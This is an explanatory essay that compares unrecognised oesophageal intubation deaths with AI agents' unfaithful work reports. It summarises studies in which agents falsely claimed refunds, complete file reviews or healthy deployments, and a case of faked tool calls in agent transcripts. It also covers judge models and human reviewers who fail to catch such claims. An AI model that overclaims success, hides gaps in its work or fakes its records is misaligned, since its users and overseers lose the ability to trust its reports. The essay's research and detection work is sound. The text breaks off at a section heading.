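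The Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation* points out that Mrs Logsdail was not difficult to intubate and that a capnograph was running throughout. As her oxygen fell, the consultant became convinced that she was having anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. He treated her for it and kept to the diagnosis when she did not improve. Her heart stopped at 15:00. At 15:11 another consultant realised that the tube was in the wrong place and replaced it. Her heart restarted, but she had irreversible brain damage and died five days later.

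Cummings found no evidence that anyone had checked the capnograph as the patient deteriorated. A junior doctor told the inquest that she had missed the flat line because she was looking at the wrong monitor, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The layout of the hospital's screens varied between rooms, which Cummings said confused staff.

Several people in the room could see that Mrs Logsdail was turning blue. A colleague of the consultant asked whether the tube was in the right place but did not pursue the question. She told the inquest that she had come to help a senior anaesthetist and assumed he had followed all the rules. Cummings described the consultant as mild-mannered and not at all dismissive, but found that his certainty was "infectious" and made it harder for others to challenge him. The consultant who eventually found the error had first spent a minute or two on an irrelevant task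 that someone had given her.

The people who came to help therefore all assumed that the tube was in the windpipe and accepted a diagnosis that seemed to explain everything else. Their arrival did not lead to more checks of the tube, because each of them took the diagnosis from the person who had made the mistake.

In other fatal cases, staff noticed that the trace was missing or abnormal but blamed something else, often cardiac arrest or severe narrowing of the airways, which anaphylaxis can cause. Chrimes and colleagues suggest that experience can make this mistake more likely. An anaesthetist who has seen many flat traces from loose connections, and none from a tube in the gullet, will expect another loose connection. That may be the more likely cause, but if the tube is in the gullet, the patient can die while she checks the connections.

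### Deciding in advance what a flat trace means

In 2018, after two similar deaths, the Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Difficult Airway Society began to promote the slogan "no trace = wrong place". It means that if the trace is flat, staff should presume the tube is in the gullet and act on that before debating other causes. Neither the consultant who intubated Mrs Logsdail nor the author of the hospital's report on her death had heard of the campaign.

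The 2022 guideline turns this into a procedure. If the trace fails any of the four criteria and there is no obvious fault that staff can fix at once, they should remove the tube and give oxygen through a mask or a device that sits above the vocal cords. They remove it because the risk that it is misplaced is unacceptable, even though they have not established that it is. The guideline accepts that staff will remove some correctly placed tubes.

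This makes sense because removing a correctly placed tube usually means only that the doctor has to put it back, while leaving a misplaced one in can kill the patient. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a misplaced tube in is 100 times as harmful as removing a good one. Removal is then the better choice whenever the chance that the tube is misplaced is above about 1%, so a doctor who is 95% sure her tube is in the right place should still take it out.

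Removing the tube is sometimes dangerous, for instance if the patient is likely to inhale vomit or staff doubt that they can get oxygen in by mask. In that case the doctor must tell the team why she believes the tube is in the windpipe and what serious harm removing it would do. Staff then look again with a laryngoscope, preferably a video one, and if possible also use a flexible camera, ultrasound or an oesophageal detector. If they cannot rule out the gullet or restore the trace, or if the patient's oxygen falls, the tube has to come out, even if there is a plausible explanation for the missing trace.

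The most common objection is that cardiac arrest can also flatten the trace, because blood that isn't moving brings no carbon dioxide to the lungs. Chrimes and colleagues reply that chest compressions move enough blood to produce a trace, which may be low but should not be flat. They concede that a reading below 1 kilopascal during good compressions can come from a correctly placed tube in a patient who is very unlikely to survive. They also point out that a misplaced tube can cause the cardiac arrest, so an arrest is a reason to check the tube rather than dismiss the trace. They argue that narrowed airways, too, are extremely unlikely to make the trace fail the criteria if the patient is given enough pressure and time to breathe out.

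A flat trace could also come from equipment failure, which is harder to rule out. Under the guideline, staff should test the capnograph before the patient is unconscious and connect it while she breathes oxygen through the mask. If it showed her breathing then and goes flat once the tube is in, a misplaced tube is more likely than a sudden fault. If staff then go back to the mask and the trace returns, the problem was with the tube.

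These precautions don't always work. El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025), in *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement*, cite a case in which staff removed a correctly placed tube because a faulty monitor showed no trace, and the patient died. They suggest the staff were following the guideline. The guideline's writers disputed the use of this case, and in a later letter, *In Response* (2025), El-Boghdadly and Pandit acknowledged that the report of the case gives little detail. *Analysis of tracheal intubation in out-of-hospital helicopter emergency medicine* describes a crew that removed a correctly placed tube from a newborn during resuscitation. The video showed the tube in the windpipe, but the crew detected no carbon dioxide.

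El-Boghdadly and Pandit also object that there is little evidence for requiring exactly seven breaths and 1 kilopascal, and that a trace can appear when the tube is not in the windpipe. In a trial they discuss, doctors deliberately left the tube's tip in the throat and still detected carbon dioxide, although the trial required only three breaths. They want doctors to combine the trace with the clinical signs and a direct view of the tube, and to recheck whenever these disagree.

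El-Boghdadly and Pandit make a strong case for a direct view of the tube, especially if a second person looks, because it provides different evidence from the carbon dioxide trace. Their case for bringing back checks of chest movement, misting and breath sounds is much weaker, since these signs reassured staff in the fatal cases. The signs could help diagnose a lung problem, but they shouldn't outweigh a flat trace. El-Boghdadly and Pandit say that both the guideline and their alternative probably need formal testing.

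### When there is some trace

Both sides agree that the 2018 slogan had a flaw. It covers only a flat trace, and people can easily infer from it that any trace means the tube is in the right place. In Joseph Parker's case, one doctor said they had seen three breaths on the monitor, and the other thought she had seen two or three.

The tube may have been in the gullet from the start. An expert told the inquest that there had probably never been a recognisable trace. The Safe Anaesthesia Liaison Group (SALG), a British patient-safety body, suggests in *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation (again)* that the tube may instead have started in the windpipe and slipped out because nobody had tied it in place. The seven-breath criterion could have caught the error if the tube was in the gullet from the start. If it slipped out later, staff would have had to check the trace again when large amounts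 of vomit appeared and his oxygen fell. The consultant who came to help did look at the monitor and saw no trace. He asked whether the tube was in the right place, checked with a laryngoscope and replaced it.

The RCoA has since replaced the slogan with the guideline's four criteria. Cook (2025), in *Time to retire 'No trace wrong place'*, supported the change, although he was an author of the campaign that had promoted the slogan. He also co-wrote the guideline. The criteria are harder to remember in an emergency than the four-word slogan, but they apply to a weak or fading trace as well as a flat one.

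The guideline is also meant to stop one person's certainty from spreading to others. The doctor says aloud what she can see as she places the tube. She and her assistant then each check the trace and state the result. The suggested wording is "I can see sustained exhaled carbon dioxide and adequate oxygen saturation. Do you agree?" The question invites disagreement, but it also gives the assistant the doctor's answer before he states his own, which primes his check. It would be better for the assistant to speak first.

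Other recommendations depend less on anyone's willingness to speak up. Manufacturers could shade in the carbon dioxide graph so that nobody confuses it with another line, and hospitals could use the same screen layout everywhere. A video laryngoscope lets the whole team see where the tube is going. It also makes misplacement less common. In the trials Cook summarises, the tube entered the gullet in about 1% of intubations with video and 3% without.

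### Whether these deaths have fallen

There is no good evidence that deaths from this mistake have fallen since the 2018 campaign. The RCoA's *Sustained Exhaled CO2* says there is evidence that "we are not winning" and that coroners still write to the RCoA about such deaths. It counts four NAP4 cases during anaesthesia, one more than the guideline does, and compares them with six in NAP7, a later audit of cardiac arrests around surgery. Numbers this small could differ by chance, and the two audits collected different kinds of cases, so the comparison can't show a trend.

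*Ex vivo investigation of a smart endotracheal tube for identifying esophageal intubation* reports that misplaced tubes fell from 3% to 8% of anaesthesia claims in an American database before 1990 to 1% to 2% between 1990 and 2013. Better monitoring is a likely reason, although the share could also have fallen because other kinds of claim became more common.

It isn't clear how many hospitals changed what they do. At the end of 2021 the RCoA asked every anaesthesia department in the UK to promote its campaign, and 55% replied. Of those, 80%, or 44% of all departments, had used team training to spread the message.

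Nobody counts the deaths systematically. Chrimes and colleagues had to collect cases from news stories and the coroners' reports they happened to know of. Cook notes that press coverage of Joseph Parker's death did not identify the misplaced tube as the cause. NHS England no longer classes an unrecognised gullet intubation as a "Never Event", a serious incident that hospitals should always be able to prevent.

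## What AI agents report and what they did

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short account of what it did, called a *work report*. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers increasingly hand a programming task to an agent and come back to a report, without following the steps in between. The report is then the reviewer's main evidence. Other agents depend on it too, because an agent that resumes a long job in a new session may have only what earlier sessions wrote down. If the report is wrong, everyone who continues the work can end up making the same false assumption.

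A work report is a weak proxy because the agent writes it about its own work. A lamp wired to a button at least depends on someone pressing the button, but an agent can write "the refund has been processed" without having tried to issue one. The operators at Rancho Seco similarly filled in a log without checking that the entries were accurate.

### One refund, from request to report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, although the airline's database has no record of either.

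Suppose she had asked to move to a cheaper flight and get the difference back. The agent has to look up her booking, find the new fare, call one software tool to change the reservation and another to issue the refund, and read the reply to each call. Suppose it looks up both fares and correctly calculates a difference of $686, but tells her that the money is on its way without calling either tool.

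| Evidence | If the agent issued the refund | If it only looked up the fares |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | Confirms a refund of $686 | Confirms a refund of $686 |
| The trace | Contains a refund call and the reply to it | Contains only lookups |
| The airline's database | Contains a refund of $686 | Contains no refund |
| The customer's card statement, days later | Shows the money | Does not show it |

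The message is the only evidence the customer has that day, and it is the same in both cases. Anyone who read the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps and the results of its tool calls, would see this error. The trace would be less useful if the payment system had accepted the refund and then failed to pay it, because the system's reply would show only that it had accepted the request, like the mail server's "250 OK". Only the customer's card statement shows whether she received the money.

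### How often a claim of success is false

Advani defines *false success* as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. He measured it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public set of test tasks. The agents came from eight model families, and another language model played the customer. After each conversation, a program compared the database with the state it should have been in.

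The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani sorted these by searching each agent's closing message for phrases used to claim completion, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I'm unable to".

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failures that were false successes | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failures the agent admitted | 38% | 28% | 79% |
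| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |

A search for phrases can mislabel a conversation as a false success. If a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes only one and truthfully confirms it, the task has failed but the message still contains a claim of completion. This probably doesn't happen often, because a person who read 100 of the conversations labelled as false successes agreed with 92 of the labels.

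In the telecom tasks, which include troubleshooting a customer's device, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the database. An agent may be less likely to claim to have fixed a phone when the customer can reply that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks, with 15 false successes, let the customer check, and telecom differs from airline and retail in other ways too.

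The counts also limit how much a reader should trust a confident closing message. In the airline and retail tasks together, agents succeeded in 4,538 of 5,826 conversations, or 78%, and produced 601 false successes. Even if every successful conversation ended with a confident message, a reader who believed all such messages would be right in 4,538 of 5,139 cases. Such a message should therefore raise her confidence from 78% to at most 88%. In telecom, the same calculation gives a rise from 89% to at most 99.6%. The same message is much better evidence in telecom because so few failures there come with it.

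The rate also varied by model. False successes made up 13% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. When Advani read Qwen's reasoning, he found that the model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

A second test used AppWorld, in which agents do chores in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then set a status field to "success" or "fail". Advani could compare this field with the state of the apps and ignore the agent's wording. Agents set the status to "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they set one. The models were older than those tested on tau2-bench. The figure covers two of the four agent designs, because Advani left out the two that chose "success" all 2,602 times they set a status.

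### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower claim, that an agent had read the files it was supposed to read. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a plan, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, carrying out a security audit, reviewing some infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files for a task fit within the amount of text that each model can handle at once, so an agent had no need to skip any.

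Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the text.

Each task also contained one to four planted defects. A separate language model compared each agent's report with the list of files touched and judged whether the report identified each defect.

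| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The instructions had asked every agent to say how it had scoped its review, so an agent could have honestly named the files it had skipped without any downside.

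Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the lines needed to find them. Across all runs, they reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all those lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim itself is unlikely to explain the difference, since agents that admitted skipping files missed even more. The comparison also pools five tasks of different difficulty, so the 1.8-fold gap may partly reflect which tasks led to false claims.

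The claim affects what the reader does next. If she learns that an agent skipped half the files, she knows she needs to look at them, but a report that the review was complete gives her no reason to. These runs also give her little reason to believe such a report. Even if agents had reported all 366 complete reviews as complete, a claim of full review would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47%.

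Counting only explicit claims of a full review would give a misleading picture of some models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but in another 54 it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the other 25.

Agents can also split a task among *subagents*, other agents that report back to the main one. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring subagents made the agents more likely to touch every file. But when agents used subagents and the review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. The main agent is then a reviewer that may know the work only through other agents'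 reports.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse than they would be on other tasks.

### False, unsupported and omitted claims

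Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents in public software projects. They picked one report from each of a random sample of sessions. One researcher compared the claims in 435 work reports with the record of what the agent had done beforehand, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

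An "unfaithful" claim here is either *false*, meaning that the records contradict it, or *unsupported*, meaning that it goes further than the records do. One agent made a false claim when it reported that a list of pending jobs had grown from 6 to 14, since it had added 4 and the total was 10. Another made an unsupported claim when it ran a code-checking program, kept only the line that said how many files had been checked, and reported "All clean." That line showed that the program had run, but not that it had found nothing wrong, and a later check found a formatting error.

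A reviewer should correct a false claim but treat an unsupported one as an open question, because it may be true. An omitted fact is harder to catch than either, because no sentence in the report is wrong. To notice that an agent skipped three files, the reviewer needs a separate list of the files it should have read.

| Kind of problem | Test | Where it appears in the three studies |
|---|---|---|
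| False claim | The records or the state of the system contradict it | All three |
| Unsupported claim | The records don't establish it | Yang and colleagues |
| Omission | The report leaves out something the user needed to know | Smyth and colleagues |

The three headline percentages therefore measure different things. Advani's is a share of failed tasks, the 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews, and Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is a share of all the reports they checked, including reports on successful work. The last is closest to what a developer might see in practice, but the developers in the sample had chosen to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample.

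Of 339 claims analysed from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. The agents had usually edited files and run tests, but then claimed more than this established. They had rarely made up the whole job.

Some of these errors closely resemble the industrial ones. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run inside, and reported that it should start normally. The plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it. The test had the same weakness as running a pump in a closed loop. Another agent sent off a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had examined the previous version, and the new one had not started. A reviewer who saw the passing result would have learned only that the old version was healthy.

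Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, although a tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These figures cover only errors that a user noticed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect, including false claims of completion. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than detection rates, and participants could not draw on failures they had never noticed.

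None of these measures shows that an agent intended to mislead anyone. Smyth and colleagues use a definition that doesn't require judging intent, and Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *MCAIR* that a mismatch between report and trace is not evidence of deliberate deception. An agent may have misread a tool's reply, or training may have rewarded it for sounding as if it had finished the task, which a later section discusses. The cause makes little difference to a reviewer deciding whether to accept the work, because the report is equally unreliable either way.

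### Doing the task and knowing whether it is done

An agent may also claim success because it can't tell that it has failed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Done, But Not Sure* with 20 models and 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agents saw only camera images, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end with a report. Chen and colleagues scored the state of the house and the report separately.

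Doubao-Seed-1.8 brought the house into the right state in 40.4% of tasks, and InternVL3.5-38B did so in 39.9%. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the right state and reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B, which often reached the goal and kept acting until it ran out of steps. Other models, including GPT-5.4, were more prone to reporting success too early. Telling the agents whether each action had worked helped most of them do the tasks, but it improved final reports only for models whose reports already tended to match the state of the house.

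A similar test suggests that some newer models judge their own work better. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program then checked the objects' positions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, standard software | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's own software |
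|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failed attempts with a false claim of success | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| Failed attempts with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Claims of success that were true | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The two columns for Opus look different only because the agent in the last column more often hit a time or step limit before it could make any claim. Among the failed attempts in which it made a claim, Opus claimed success in about half under both sets of software. Astra did so in 3 of 17.

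The bottom row is the most useful to a reviewer. It depends on skill as well as honesty, because an agent that rarely fails has fewer opportunities to claim success falsely. Astra did better on both, but it had only 20 failed attempts, all in simulated robot tasks, and it used different software from either Opus set-up. This is too little evidence to conclude that its reports on other work are reliable.

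Developers have started to track the problem themselves. Smyth and colleagues summarise several recent *system cards*, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI had earlier reported changing its training to reduce false claims by an older model, o3. The three GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, which is a good reason not to take a developer's reported fix for one model as evidence about the next.

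### Language models as reviewers

Companies that run thousands of agents can't have people read every trace, so many use a second language model, called a *judge*, to decide whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five judges from four developers on about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from tau2-bench. Each judge read the conversation, including the tool results, and gave a verdict and a confidence level.

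Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. He varied the instructions, for instance by giving the judges a checklist or telling them to go through the conversation step by step. The best result in any condition was 0.64. Giving a judge the full specification of the task, with the list of actions the agent should have taken, did not help.

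Advani's explanation is that the judges followed confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges from different developers rated conversations that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for success than those that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. Confident wording can't help a judge tell false successes from real ones, because both end with it.

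The closing message is probably only part of the explanation, because removing it did not help much. When Advani removed it, the best judge improved from 0.58 to 0.64, three others improved by less than 0.08, and one got slightly worse. The judges still had the tool calls and their results, but mostly failed to determine from these whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

He also tested three of the judges on AppWorld, where they read only the list of actions. He concluded that they took a long, complex series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing. The best judge scored 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. All 200 runs were failures, so the score measures only whether the judges were more suspicious of agents that had claimed success than of agents that had admitted failure.

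The tau2-bench results are a reason to be wary of relying on a panel of judges. Three models from three companies were all biased towards confident wording. A company that took the majority verdict would be hoping that the judges make different mistakes, as people hoped separately written programs would in the 1980s. Advani scored each judge alone and did not count how often two of them misjudged the same conversation, so his data can't be used to measure how dependent their errors are. If false successes are hard for all of them to detect, a third judge will add little.

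A different kind of method may add more. Advani trained a simple statistical program to recognise false successes from the words and short phrases in a conversation. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. Combining its scores with the judge's raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86, because the two methods caught partly different cases.

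The program doesn't check whether anything happened either. It learns which phrases tend to accompany failure in one kind of work. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help choose which cases a person should look at, as he recommends.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues built an automated reviewer, FaithDetector, that did much better. It uses GPT-6 Astra and first splits the work report into separate claims. For each claim, it searches the trace for evidence and checks whether the records support the claim, guided by the researchers' list of common errors. It then returns a verdict with the relevant passage. It isn't given anything from after the report, such as a user's complaint.

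They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and got a *macro-F1* of 93.06%. This score combines two kinds of mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful, here 90.93%, and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flagged, here 86.98%. F1 combines them so that a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

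The F1 score is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. This averaging matters because roughly four out of five claims were faithful, so a detector that approved every claim would be right about 80% of the time while catching no errors.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and traces and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Its macro-F1 was 80.42%. For every 100 unfaithful claims, the model prompted this way found 60 and raised about 16 false alarms, while FaithDetector found 87 and raised about 9.

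One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but the plain request did not. Reviewers who have to look up each claim are probably less likely to trust a false one just because most of the report is accurate. A more specific checklist had similarly helped nurses with chemotherapy pumps.

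FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. That kind of installation normally creates the file, and the researchers had accepted the claim.

### Why the results differ so much

Advani's judges did little better than chance, and FaithDetector did well. Their scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but FaithDetector clearly performed much better. A newer model, better access to records or an easier task could each explain part of the difference.

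Access to records can't be the main reason, because Advani's judges could also read the tool calls and their results. In another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues gave two judges either an agent's final answer alone or the answer with the full trace. The trace raised the AUROC of one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 0.02 to 0.08, depending on which model had done the work. The AUROC of the other judge, GPT-4o-mini, barely rose in two cases and fell by 0.07 in the third. Both judges generally did about as well with only the last 30% of the trace, possibly because the rest contained much irrelevant detail.

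Which model judges probably matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than any of Advani's judges, and it did fairly well even with the plain request. But nobody has published a test of Astra on Advani's conversations, or of his judges on Yang and colleagues' reports, so we can only guess how large the effect is.

Yang and colleagues' detector also had an easier task in one important respect, because it judged whether the trace supported a claim, and the researchers had used the same trace to decide the right answer. Advani's judges could not see the final state of the database and had to infer from the tool calls whether it was right. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and the detector may share errors, in which case the detector's real accuracy would be lower than its score.

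The best evidence about method comes from Yang and colleagues' study, which compared FaithDetector with a plain request using the same model and records. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was about 13 points higher. The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped, because FaithDetector used a list of common errors, treated each claim separately and gave its answers in a different form.

If the agent never tested the plug-in inside the real program, a detector of this kind can use the trace to show that a claim about the plug-in is unsupported, but not whether the plug-in works. The trace may also be unreliable if the agent can influence it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence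 of faked tool calls. Software that the agent can't alter should therefore record the trace.

When the outcome is recorded in another system, a reviewer can check it there instead of relying on the agent's report or the trace. The airline could have a program look up every refund that its agents claim to have made and hold back the closing message until it finds the payment. Advani recommends such checks when the stakes are high. They are straightforward for refunds, because the program only has to find a single database entry, but much harder for a claim such as "I have reviewed all the files and found no security problems".

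## How well people catch errors in AI agents' work

An airline can look up a refund in its database, but someone has to examine a piece of code to find out whether it handles every case correctly. In recent experiments, people who had an agent's finished work and the tools to test it still missed many of its errors.

### Thirty-six people check an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, analysed the results of 36 people who knew at least the basics of the Python programming language. Each did six short tasks, such as working out members' bills or merging class timetables, using code written by an AI agent. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. They could not see what the checks tested, but the researchers had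 told them that only basic functions were covered.

Two of each person's six tasks came with correct code. Two others came with code that failed the checks and a comment explaining what was wrong. The remaining two each contained a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no warning and fails none of the checks supplied with the work. Participants readily found the errors that the checks exposed, but they found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result.

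The billing task shows what it took to find an error. The code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code correctly ignored cancelled charges but did not subtract refunds. The amounts below are invented but follow the task's rules.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
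| Approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test, which tries a refund, can reveal the mistake. Rerunning the supplied example gives the same answer, which already looked right. Testing a cancelled charge is more thoughtful because the test comes from the requirements, but the faulty code passes it too. Participants who didn't try a refund could catch the mistake only by reading the code.

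Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got.

| Stage | Reviews that reached it | Why others stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the supplied checks | 71 | 6 did nothing more |
| Made some extra check | 65 | 23 made only general checks, such as rerunning an example |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a plausible risk that was not the real one |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 did not realise what the evidence meant |
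| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which makes 28.

Participants had already made an extra check in 37 of the 43 reviews that failed, so telling them to check more would have helped them little. More than half of the failures (23) came from checks too general to expose the defect. In five others, the participant had the evidence on the screen but misread it, much as the operators at Three Mile Island explained away a hot pipe.

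The participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether the code worked. In 34 of the 43 failed reviews (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Time was a better guide to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that difference must be the time they took to make and test the repair, so it doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful reviews (62%, compared with 43% in the others), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures diligence by counting keystrokes could therefore give successful reviews lower scores.

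People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

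Success varied even more between tasks than between people. Of the 12 participants given the billing defect, nine fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable defect, in which the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Participants were nearly as confident about the timetable as about the bills.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer would help. One person failed to fix the defect 61% of the time, averaged over the six tasks. When everyone who did the same task is paired up, both members of a pair failed about 39% of the time. That average would still have been about 37% if the two people's failures had been independent, so the result is mainly due to how often each reviewer fails alone, and little of it is due to reviewers failing on the same tasks. For the timetable defect, both failed in 83% of pairs.

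After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They recognised the defect in 54% of reviews, up from 31%, but were no more likely to make an extra check. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the gain. Few reviewers at work find out so quickly which of their approvals were wrong.

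### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user said that an AI's reference to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". The researchers varied the order of the tasks to test whether a visible failure has a lasting effect.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A single success may restore a reviewer's trust, but the evidence is weak because the group that saw correct code in between had only six people.

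Another reason for caution is that participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session. If alertness had simply worn off, the second group should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%. The intervening success may have made people less careful than they were at the start, but it seems at least as likely that six people happened to do badly.

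### Believing the log and not the cart

An answer that an agent has pieced together from several websites is often harder to test than code, which a programmer can run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. The screen shows the agent's plan, a written log of each action and screenshots of the pages the agent visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

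In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added all three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was a proxy for the outcome, which was the contents of the cart. Unlike a nurse with an empty vial, this participant could have checked the outcome directly.

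Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. All the arithmetic after such an assumption can be correct, just as two nurses can calculate correctly from a wrong weight.

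Participants sometimes saw a warning sign but carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

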